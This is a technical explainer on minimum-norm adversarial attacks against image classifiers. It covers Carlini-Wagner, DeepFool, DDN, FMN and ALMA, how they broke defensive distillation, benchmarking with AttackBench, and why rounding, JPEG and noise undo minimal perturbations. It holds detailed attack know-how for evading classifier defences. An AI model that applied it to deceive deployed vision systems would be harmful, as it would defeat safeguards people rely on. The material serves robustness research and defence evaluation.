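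Carlini and Wagner adopted the tanh substitution, though their results don't show that it beats simple projection. For f₆ and a random target, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the function. The practical advantage of tanh is that it works with any unmodified optimiser.

### The full attack

With these choices, the attack searches for the w that will

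minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)),

where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the original image and t is the target class. Both stay fixed.
- w holds one number per pixel value, and these are the only numbers the optimiser changes. The altered image is x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).
- The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation.
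- Z(x′)ₜ is the target's logit, and the inner maximum is the highest logit of any other class. Their difference is the gap the target still has to close.
- κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter, the logit margin by which the target must win. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero in their main experiments, so a bare win is enough and f is the same as f₆.
- c is the weight of the second term relative to the first.

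The objective uses logits, so the software released with the paper, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), requires a version of the network without its softmax step.

The attack uses the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable to its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases it came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

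An outer loop searches for c. The implementation by Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked, for a default total of nine values across both stages. In the one-dimensional example, where success requires a c of about 1.6, it would try 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and 1.5625. The first four and the last would fail, leaving 2.125 as the smallest value that worked. The program runs 10,000 steps for each value and keeps the closest successful image it finds at any step, so the oscillations across the boundary do less harm.

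Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner describe starting the search from several random points that are no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. The *l2_attack.py* program instead starts from the original image every time.

### How much smaller are the perturbations?

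Carlini and Wagner compared the attack with their own implementation of DeepFool on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the easiest target. To find it, they tried all nine wrong classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a random sample of 100 for ImageNet. Both attacks changed the label of every image. The table gives mean L2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

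| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | Carlini-Wagner, random target | Carlini-Wagner, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as large on ImageNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached a randomly chosen class with a smaller perturbation than DeepFool used to reach any wrong class.

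The CIFAR-10 gap probably overstates the difference. The network was only 80% accurate there, and Carlini and Wagner point out that images it already gets wrong count as zero distance for the easiest target. If a fifth of the distances behind the 0.17 are zeros, the mean for the remaining images is about 0.21. The original DeepFool has no such zeros because it tries to change the network's initial label even when that label is wrong, so the gap would be closer to fourfold.

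The network's max-pooling layers may also have put DeepFool at a disadvantage. DeepFool did especially badly with such layers in the ResNet-18 test by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues.

These distances are also much shorter than those in the comparison of the seven functions, where f₆ averaged 1.94 on MNIST for the easiest target. That comparison is therefore useful for ranking the functions, but not for estimating the minimal perturbation.

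### The cost in time

Trying nine values of c with 10,000 steps each takes 90,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, but chose not to publish exact times because they had optimised some programs more than others. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image, and running hundreds of images at once on a graphics card made the L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster.

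Zhang and colleagues timed 100 steps of the attack at 1.53 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, 90,000 steps would take about 23 minutes. That is too slow for adversarial training, which needs new examples for every batch of images, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to alter one picture.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* mentions the option of fixing c and skipping the outer loop. This saves computation, but the right c varies from image to image. Zhang and colleagues allowed the attack only 100 steps in total on Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner had used. With five values of c and 20 steps each, it always succeeded, at a mean distance of 1.70. With a single fixed c and 100 steps, the mean distance was 2.57 and 3% of the attacks failed. Both distances are far above the full search's 0.32, and later attacks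 make much better use of a small number of steps.

### Rounding can undo the attack

The optimiser works with real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker has to round the values before saving or sending the picture, so 127.3 becomes 127. Researchers call this the discretisation problem.

Rounding can severely affect a minimal perturbation. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, so an L2 distance of 0.32 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about a sixth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. If the attack spread that change evenly, rounding would erase all of it, so the perturbation has to concentrate on fewer values to survive. Each value that changes in a stored image must change by at least a full step, so a stored image at a distance of 0.32 can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values.

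Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding pixel values to whole numbers "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". If rounding makes the image lose the target label, they use a greedy search of nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time until the label returns. They report that this search never failed, and their published success rates are for rounded images.

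Without the repair, rounding does much more than slight damage. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 publicly available attack and verification tools with their default settings and rounded the results. The table shows the success rates of four attacks on the same 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |
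| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |

The figures aren't a fair comparison of the first two attacks. DeepFool ran against a different network and was untargeted, so it failed only if the original label came back. The Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted, so it also failed if the rounded image had a wrong label other than the target.

The basic iterative method survived rounding because it moves pixel values in whole steps and does not try to stop at the boundary where the label changes. Bu and colleagues then ran it in Foolbox, another library of attacks, which by default searches for that boundary between the original and the altered image. Because this search stops at the boundary and leaves fractional pixel values, rounding undid 90% of the attack's successes.

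Bu and colleagues also obtained the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with the greedy repair. On MNIST, it greatly reduced the losses from rounding without making the perturbations longer. Another solution is to round during the search instead of at the end, so that later steps can compensate for the rounding. Using their own attack on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean distance after 100 steps was 1.43 when they rounded once at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every step.

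### Breaking defensive distillation

The attack became a standard test for defences largely because it broke defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues had reported that this training method cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to 0.5%.

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities at the same temperature, but is then used without the division. Because it learned to produce logits that are still large enough after division by T, its undivided logits are extremely large. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation at T = 100 raised the average total size of the logits from 5.8 to 482.

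Softmax turns such logits into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic often rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. The gradients of the probabilities then become zero, so attacks that rely on them, including L-BFGS with cross-entropy, have no direction to move in, even though the boundary is still nearby. This is called gradient masking: the model appears robust only because the attacker's gradients are missing or useless.

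The hinge f₆ avoids the problem because it doesn't use the probabilities. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack changed the label that the distilled networks gave to every image, and on MNIST the temperature did not affect the distance it needed. L-BFGS also worked again once it used the new objective instead of cross-entropy.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no protection. That is fair for MNIST, where the mean distance for the easiest target rose only from 1.36 to 1.7. On CIFAR-10 it roughly doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36, but that is still a very small perturbation. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with a higher κ and transferring the resulting images to the distilled one.

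## How close do these attacks come to the true minimum?

The Carlini-Wagner attack showed that many of DeepFool's perturbations were several times longer than necessary, and later attacks have improved on Carlini and Wagner's. Nobody knows how much shorter the perturbations could be, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare this to looking for software bugs, where failing to find any doesn't prove there are none. An exhaustive search or a formal proof would settle the question, but they consider both too computationally demanding to be practical.

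### A weak attack flatters the classifier

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, as DeepFool did for the network with max-pooling. It can also hide a real difference between two defences. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tested two defended MNIST networks with three attacks. Mądry and colleagues had trained one network to resist L-infinity perturbations. Rony and colleagues had trained the other on examples from DDN, the attack their paper introduces. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5.

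| Attack | Mądry and colleagues' network | DDN-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.0% | 88.0% |
| DDN | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Shortest perturbation from any of the three | 67.3% | 87.2% |

The two networks are about equal when measured with DeepFool, but 20 points apart when measured with the shortest perturbation any attack found for each image. The values in the last row are also lower than any single attack's, because no attack was the best on every image.

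A weak attack can make even an undefended network look robust. With an L2 budget of 0.5, DeepFool reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 38.3%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 0.2%.

### DDN: separating direction from length

The search over c makes the Carlini-Wagner attack slow. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best c for an image ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no c. It keeps a radius ε, which is the length the perturbation must have, and repeats these steps:

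1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to a set length α, and add it to the perturbation r.
2. If the image had a wrong label at the start of the round, reduce ε by 5%. If it still had the right label, increase ε by 5%.
3. Stretch or shrink r to length ε without changing its direction.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an 8-bit image.

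The radius starts at 1, and α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01. The attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label in any round. The 5% is chosen so that 100 reductions in a row would shrink the radius from 1 to about 0.006, which is equivalent to changing a single pixel value by one and a half steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁x₂ starting from (2, 1), the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1, and DeepFool's perturbation had length 1.086. The table shows DDN's first five rounds with α held at 1 and no clipping or rounding.

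| Round | Radius ε | New point | Has the label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | (1.530, 0.061) | no |
| 2 | 1.103 | (1.720, −0.066) | yes |
| 3 | 1.047 | (1.878, −0.040) | yes |
| 4 | 0.995 | (1.951, 0.006) | no |
| 5 | 1.045 | (1.973, −0.044) | yes |

The first step goes down and to the left, as DeepFool's did. Later gradients point almost straight down, and each rescaling shrinks the remaining leftward movement, which corrects the direction. From round 3 on, the attack alternates between success and failure. Each pair of rounds multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations slowly get shorter, reaching a length of 1.001 by round 39.

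DDN can use cross-entropy without the drawbacks described earlier. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length removes the effect of its size, and whether the radius grows depends only on the predicted label. Going far past the boundary to lower the loss therefore does not help the attack.

Rony and colleagues compared how much computation untargeted attacks needed on 1,000 images per dataset. The table shows DDN with 100 rounds and the Carlini-Wagner attack with its full search. They gave no times for DeepFool because the program they used ran on a CPU, one image at a time.

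| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Gradients per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.40 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.97 | 98 | none given |
| MNIST | DDN | 100% | 1.46 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 25 | none given |
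| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 41 | none given |
| ImageNet | DDN | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |

DDN came within 5% of the Carlini-Wagner distance on MNIST and found smaller distances on the other two datasets, while computing hundreds of times fewer gradients. DeepFool did surprisingly well on ImageNet, with a median distance of 0.27, against 0.32 for DDN and 0.40 for Carlini-Wagner. The DDN figures are for rounded images, which may account for part of the gap.

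The largest improvement was for difficult targets. Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean distance of 2.22 for the hardest of 100 random ImageNet classes. DDN averaged 1.22 with 1,000 rounds, so the earlier figure was probably at least 1.8 times the true minimum.

### FMN: the same idea for other norms

DDN works only for the L2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended it to three others: L-infinity, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values). Their attack, FMN, also alternates between updating the perturbation and adjusting a radius, but it differs from DDN in several ways:

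- The perturbation may be shorter than the radius. DDN always stretches it to the full length, which hinders the search under norms that favour changing few pixels.
- The loss is the difference between logits, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.
- FMN needs no starting radius. Until it first changes the label, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the logit gap by the size of the gradient, much as DeepFool does.
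- The percentage by which the radius changes falls over time, so the perturbation settles closer to the boundary.

FMN can also start from an image of another class and work back towards the original.

For the L2 norm, FMN came within 10% of its final result after 7 to 190 passes through the network, depending on the model. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 33 to 913. On an ordinary MNIST network, the two attacks' median perturbations were similar, at 1.41 and 1.49. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median was 1.23 and Carlini-Wagner's was 4.22, even though Pintor and colleagues had tuned both attacks separately for each image.

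The right settings also depend on the network. HO-FMN, from Mura and colleagues, tries 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for FMN, and tunes each one with 32 trial runs. They tested it only under the L-infinity norm, on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks and three defended ImageNet networks. It reduced robust accuracy further than APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on seven of the CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks. Tuning one combination on 128 images took about four and a half minutes, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single FMN run.

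### ALMA: adjusting the penalty during the attack

ALMA keeps the penalty from the Carlini-Wagner attack but doesn't restart for each new value of c. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) takes the method from general optimisation theory, where an augmented Lagrangian is a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts as it runs. ALMA raises this weight, μ, while the image keeps its original label and lowers it once the label is wrong.

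The slope of the penalty function determines the size of each correction. Let y be the logit margin of the correct class, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that the scale of the logits doesn't matter. When y is positive, the slope is μ + 2μρy + ½ρ²y², where ρ controls how sharply the penalty grows. When y is negative, the slope is μ/(1 − ρy)². With μ and ρ both at 1, the slope is 2.125 for y = 0.5 and 0.44 for y = −0.5.

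A textbook augmented Lagrangian method would nearly solve the problem before each correction of μ, which takes too long for an attack. ALMA corrects μ after every step, but this made μ fluctuate, so ALMA averages the corrections. In runs of 1,000 steps, the new μ is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the slope, which gives 1.11 in the first case above. For one example digit in the paper, averaging shortened the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

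Rony and colleagues ran ALMA on three ImageNet networks, one ordinary and two defended, and took the geometric mean of the three median L2 distances. It was 0.35 for ALMA, 0.36 for FMN, 0.50 for DDN and 0.57 for Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner result was still 0.57 with ten times as many steps, so too few steps doesn't explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner was close to the best, at 0.40 compared with 0.38 for ALMA. On one defended MNIST network, however, Carlini-Wagner changed the label of only 3% of the images, while ALMA succeeded on all of them.

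ALMA can also minimise measures other than norms, including two designed to match human perception of colour and similarity.

### AttackBench: scoring attacks against the best known result

The inventors of the attacks made these comparisons themselves and chose the networks, settings and number of steps. Cinà and colleagues therefore tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, using default settings and a combined total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image.

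Since the true minimum is unknown, AttackBench substitutes the shortest perturbation that any attack in the pool found for each image. These distances give the best known curve of robust accuracy against budget, or robustness curve. A weaker attack gives a higher curve, and the optimality score measures how far above the best curve it lies:

score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

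Suppose the best distances for four images are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the classifier labels all four correctly without an attack. Then ρ₀ε₀ is 0.9, and A* is the average distance, 0.45. If another attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, the last counts only as 0.9, so A is 0.525 and the score is (0.9 − 0.525)/(0.9 − 0.45), or 83%. The attack changed the label of the fourth image, but this counts as a failure because the perturbation was longer than 0.9.

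A score of 100% would not prove that an attack had found the true minimum, because every attack in the pool could have missed a shorter perturbation. This is a realistic concern because, as Pintor and colleagues point out, most attacks are small variations on the same technique and tend to fail together.

On five CIFAR-10 networks under the L2 norm, DDN and APGD tied for first with an average score of 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, but Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeded.

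DeepFool was among the five worst attacks, scoring 40.6% in the Foolbox library and 32.3% in the ART library. The Foolbox version scored 67.2% on an ordinary network but only 0.9% on a network designed to hide its gradients, although it changed the label of every image there.

The Carlini-Wagner attack ranked below the best five attacks but above the worst ones. Its published scores, averaged over the five networks, range from 65% to 82% depending on the library. The next table compares the five implementations on two of these networks.

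| Library | Ordinary network: score | Ordinary network: success | Defended network: score | Defended network: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 100% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 100% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| ART | 84.8% | 99.5% | 68.8% | 61.2% |

On the defended network, the same attack therefore succeeded on only 61% of the images when run in ART, but on 99% when run in CleverHans, a library that researchers have also used to test JPEG compression. ART's success rate is lower partly because it computes the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference, so it reaches its limit on passes through the network sooner.

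Cinà and colleagues also had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner attack's search to fit the limit of 2,000 passes, so its scores show how well it does within that limit rather than its best result.

### Why one budget is not enough

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues went from ranking single attacks to combining them. Their L2 pool contains DDN, FMN, ALMA, a version of APGD adapted to search for the smallest radius in one run, and two attacks based on primal-dual gradient descent, PDGD and PDPGD. It leaves out Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

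They built each ensemble by giving more passes at each step to whichever attack raised the average optimality score most per pass. With 4,000 passes in total, the L2 ensemble consisted of ALMA, PDGD and two versions of APGD. DDN received no passes despite ranking first in AttackBench, presumably because it could add little to what the other attacks already found.

Scionis and colleagues compared this ensemble with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard test for defended networks. The ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 defences that they had not used to build it. The comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because the best known distances come from its own pool and because they had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. But the ensemble also matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at AutoAttack's usual L2 budgets, where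 neither problem arises. Under the L-infinity norm, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13, even with 12,000 passes.

AutoAttack normally measures accuracy at one budget, which Scionis and colleagues argue can mislead because robustness curves cross. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another had 58.9%. The second did better at larger budgets and was slightly ahead on the area under the whole curve. Which defence is better therefore depends on the perturbations one expects.

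Using whole curves also means that some comparisons need less computation. More computation can only lower a curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, finishing the test can't raise it above the established one. A stronger attack on the established defence could still change the order.

All the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't faithfully evaluate defences with steps that have no useful gradient. Standard JPEG compression is one such defence because it rounds its data. A high curve for a defence like this could result from gradient masking alone.

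### What the two older attacks are still good for

DeepFool is too inaccurate to measure robustness, because the distances it finds are not reliably minimal. But it is fast, which makes it useful for producing many examples near the decision boundary of an ordinary network.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is still close to the best on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks if the implementation is sound, but DDN, FMN and ALMA achieve similar results with far less computation. On defended networks it can fail badly, so it shouldn't be the only test. Unlike DDN and FMN, it has a confidence parameter, κ, which makes it particularly useful for studying compression because the same attack can produce either a bare change of label or a much more confident error.

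## Why does compression undo a minimal perturbation?

A minimal adversarial example lies at the decision boundary or barely past it, so even a slight disturbance can move it back. This doesn't explain how often compression restores the correct label, because random disturbances near a flat boundary would restore at most about half the labels, and compression restores far more. This is probably because compression erases part of the perturbation and the boundary is slightly curved.

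### What JPEG does to an image

Besides fine detail, JPEG discards small differences in colour. It works in six steps:

1. The encoder converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values, called chroma.
2. It reduces the resolution of the chroma, usually by keeping one average for every 2 by 2 square of pixels.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
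4. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern.
5. It divides each coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number. A lossless step then packs these numbers into the file.
6. The decoder multiplies the whole numbers by the same table entries, reverses the DCT and converts the result back into 8-bit pixels.

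For a row of eight values x₀ to x₇, the DCT coefficient number k is

λₖ · Σ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 16),

where the sum runs over n from 0 to 7, λ₀ is √(1/8) and every other λₖ is 1/2. The encoder transforms the rows of a block and then the columns. The first coefficient measures the block's average level, and later ones measure finer and finer stripes, or higher frequencies. The DCT itself loses nothing. It also preserves the L2 norm, so a perturbation has the same length in coefficients as in pixel values.

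Das and colleagues attribute most of the saving, and most of the loss of quality, to the fifth step. The table entry for a coefficient is its step size. In the usual table for brightness, the step sizes range from 10 to 121 at quality factor 50 and are mostly larger for high frequencies. At quality factor 75, they are half as large.

### Rounding can erase a change or enlarge it

If a coefficient has a step of 24, values between −12 and 12 round to 0, and values between 12 and 36 round to 1, which decodes to 24. The table shows what happens when an attack raises the coefficient by 3.

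| Original | After the attack | Original decodes to | Attacked version decodes to | Change after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 14 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

In the first case the change vanishes, and in the second it becomes eight times as large. In *Feature Distillation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) identify this amplification as a weakness of JPEG as a defence, because the rounding error can exceed the adversarial change that caused it.

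How often each case occurs depends on the image. In photographs, most high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, so a small change rarely pushes one across a rounding threshold. Suppose the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, with a standard deviation of 5. With a rounding step of 24, a change of 3 then disappears about 97% of the time, and the average change falls to about 0.8. If the coefficients were spread evenly instead, a change of 3 would cross a threshold 3 times in 24 and become a change of 24 each time. The average change would still be 3, so rounding would add noise without weakening the attack on average.

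Liu and colleagues avoid the second case by quantising the image with the same step before the attacker gets it. Its coefficients are then multiples of the step, so a second round of quantisation erases any change smaller than half a step. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, no coefficient changes by more than 8ε, so a step larger than 16ε is enough.

Ordinary photographs rarely meet this condition by the time they reach a classifier. Most began as JPEG files, but resizing and cropping shift the blocks and change the coefficients.

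### Why a small disturbance is enough

Suppose DeepFool has pushed an image across a flat boundary at distance d. With the 2% overshoot, the perturbation has length 1.02d and the image is 0.02d past the boundary. Removing 0.02/1.02 of the perturbation, just under 2%, restores the label. In practice, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found with their shrinking test that the share that must be removed is often nearer 10%, which is still small.

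Compression can undo a minimal perturbation without shrinking it evenly. The perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so each DCT coefficient contributes to the crossing in proportion to its square. If compression erases only the coefficients that account for 5% of the perturbation's squared length, the image moves back by 5% of the perturbation's length, measured perpendicular to the boundary.

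If distance from the boundary matters this much, examples that lie deeper in the wrong class should be harder to restore, and the evidence supports this. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) studied examples from PGD, a fixed-budget attack, in *The Odds are Odd*. Along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, the label changed 43% of the way on average, so PGD had moved the image more than twice as far as necessary. Adding noise to these examples raised the probability of the right class faster than that of any other alternative, but generally not enough to overtake the wrong class.

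*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) similarly reports that ordinary adversarial images lie very close to the boundary, while images that an attacker has designed to withstand random noise lie farther away.

Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, added increasing amounts of noise to Carlini-Wagner examples made from individual ImageNet images. As the noise increased, the label changed from wrong to right and eventually to an unrelated class. The range of noise strengths that gave the right label was wide when the adversarial image was close to the original and narrowed as the adversarial perturbation grew.

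### Random error should restore only half the labels

A codec also introduces errors unrelated to the attack. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the error perpendicular to it can change the label. A random error is as likely to push the image deeper into the wrong class as back toward the correct one. Since the image starts slightly past the boundary, a little less than half of such errors restore the label.

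For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the restored share is

Φ(−s/σ),

where s is the distance past the boundary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the boundary is 0.3 away from the original image, a 2% overshoot gives s = 0.006. Noise with σ = 0.01 then restores 27% of labels, and σ = 0.03 restores 42%. Stronger noise brings the share closer to 50% but never above it. With more than two classes it may be lower, because some images land in a third class.

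*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to clean images. If a linear classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its boundary is 0.23 away from that image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than twenty times that distance, because it is spread over 3,072 pixel values. Few of the noisy copies cross the boundary because hardly any of the noise points towards it.

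Random noise has to be much longer than a well-aimed perturbation to have the same effect, even at a flat boundary. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of 3.9, thirteen times the 0.3 in the example above, although it changes a typical pixel value by only two or three steps out of 255. Adversarial examples can therefore be fragile even if, as *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) found, only noise considerably stronger than the original distortion takes images completely out of the adversarial regions. The paper concluded that these regions are not isolated pockets.

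The limit of one half doesn't match what happens in practice. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested several kinds of noise and compression against Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks tuned to keep the perturbation small. At the best strength for each, accuracy recovered from zero to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, roughly nine tenths of clean accuracy. Noise did about as well as compression. The compression methods were a filter that removes high frequencies, a reduction in colour depth and a simplified matrix, and did not include JPEG.

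In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took an image of a handwritten 0, ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack towards each of the nine other digits, and drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each resulting adversarial example. For most of the nine examples, the classifier labelled more than half of the points 0, which couldn't happen if the boundary were flat and the errors symmetric.

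The errors weren't quite symmetric, however. Much of an MNIST image is pure black, and Cao and Gong kept all values between 0 and 1, so the random changes could only brighten the black pixels. Part of the recovery may come from that brightening. The experiment also used only one image of a digit.

### What brings back the other half?

**Partial removal of the perturbation.** JPEG can restore more labels than random error would if it tends to move the image back toward the original. A small bias is enough. In the example with a boundary at 0.3, if the codec's own error behaves like noise with σ = 0.01, the codec has to remove about 6% of the perturbation's effect to restore 90% of labels. With σ = 0.03, it has to remove about 15%.

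In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) proposed a reason for such a bias. Classifiers learn mostly from JPEG-compressed images, so an attack may move an image outside the set of pictures that JPEG produces, and recompression may bring it back. They tested this on OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with JPEG at quality factor 75. As a control, they randomly shuffled the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image's pixel values and added them to the same adversarial image.

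| Image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 58% |
| After FGSM with ε = 1 | 23% |
| After FGSM, then JPEG | 48% |
| After FGSM, then shuffled JPEG changes | 7% |

The shuffled changes are the same size as the real ones, so the pattern of JPEG's changes matters. But the table gives no accuracy for clean images with shuffled changes, and this old network may have handled such noise poorly. The attack was also FGSM, which doesn't stop at the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the size of a disturbance matters more than its type, perhaps because they used newer networks and perturbations close to minimal, and tuned the strength of the noise instead of fixing it at JPEG's level.

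An ordinary JPEG encoder accepts only 8-bit whole-number pixel values, so a test that starts from an attack's fractional output must round it before compressing it. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, this rounding alone restored the original label for 77 of 100 DeepFool examples.

Rounding produces that result by erasing small changes outright, as in the double quantisation of Liu and colleagues. Random error can't explain it, because rounding errors have a standard deviation of only about 0.0011 on the 0-to-1 scale, and by the formula above such weak noise would restore almost no labels in the example. Rounding may therefore account for some of the success credited to JPEG. Measuring JPEG's own contribution requires comparing JPEG-compressed images with images that have only been rounded.

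**Curvature of the boundary.** Adding noise worked as a defence in Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, although it removes nothing from the perturbation. The most natural explanation is the shape of the boundary. Suppose the wrong class's region is a very shallow dome that points towards the original image, with the adversarial example just inside its top. Any sideways move then takes the image closer to the edge of the dome or out of it. A small step in one sideways direction has almost no effect, but noise takes a small step in every direction at once, and together these steps can move the image out of the dome.

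If the boundary has average curvature κ and the image has n pixel values, the sideways noise moves the image outwards relative to the boundary by about ½κnσ². The next table uses n = 150,528 and κ = 0.0005, and the example is again 0.006 past the boundary.

| Noise σ | In steps of an 8-bit pixel | Labels restored, flat boundary | Labels restored, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 27% | 41% |
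| 0.02 | 5.1 | 38% | 67% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 42% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 45% | 96% |

A boundary with a curvature of 0.0005 curves like a sphere of radius 2,000, which is about ten times the L2 length of a typical image of this size (about 200). The boundary would look flat in most pictures of a two-dimensional slice.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in a few, with a consistent bias towards one sign. The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. A set of 200 curved directions, out of 3,072 directions in total, captured 60% to 64% of the length of DeepFool's perturbations, compared with 25% for random noise.

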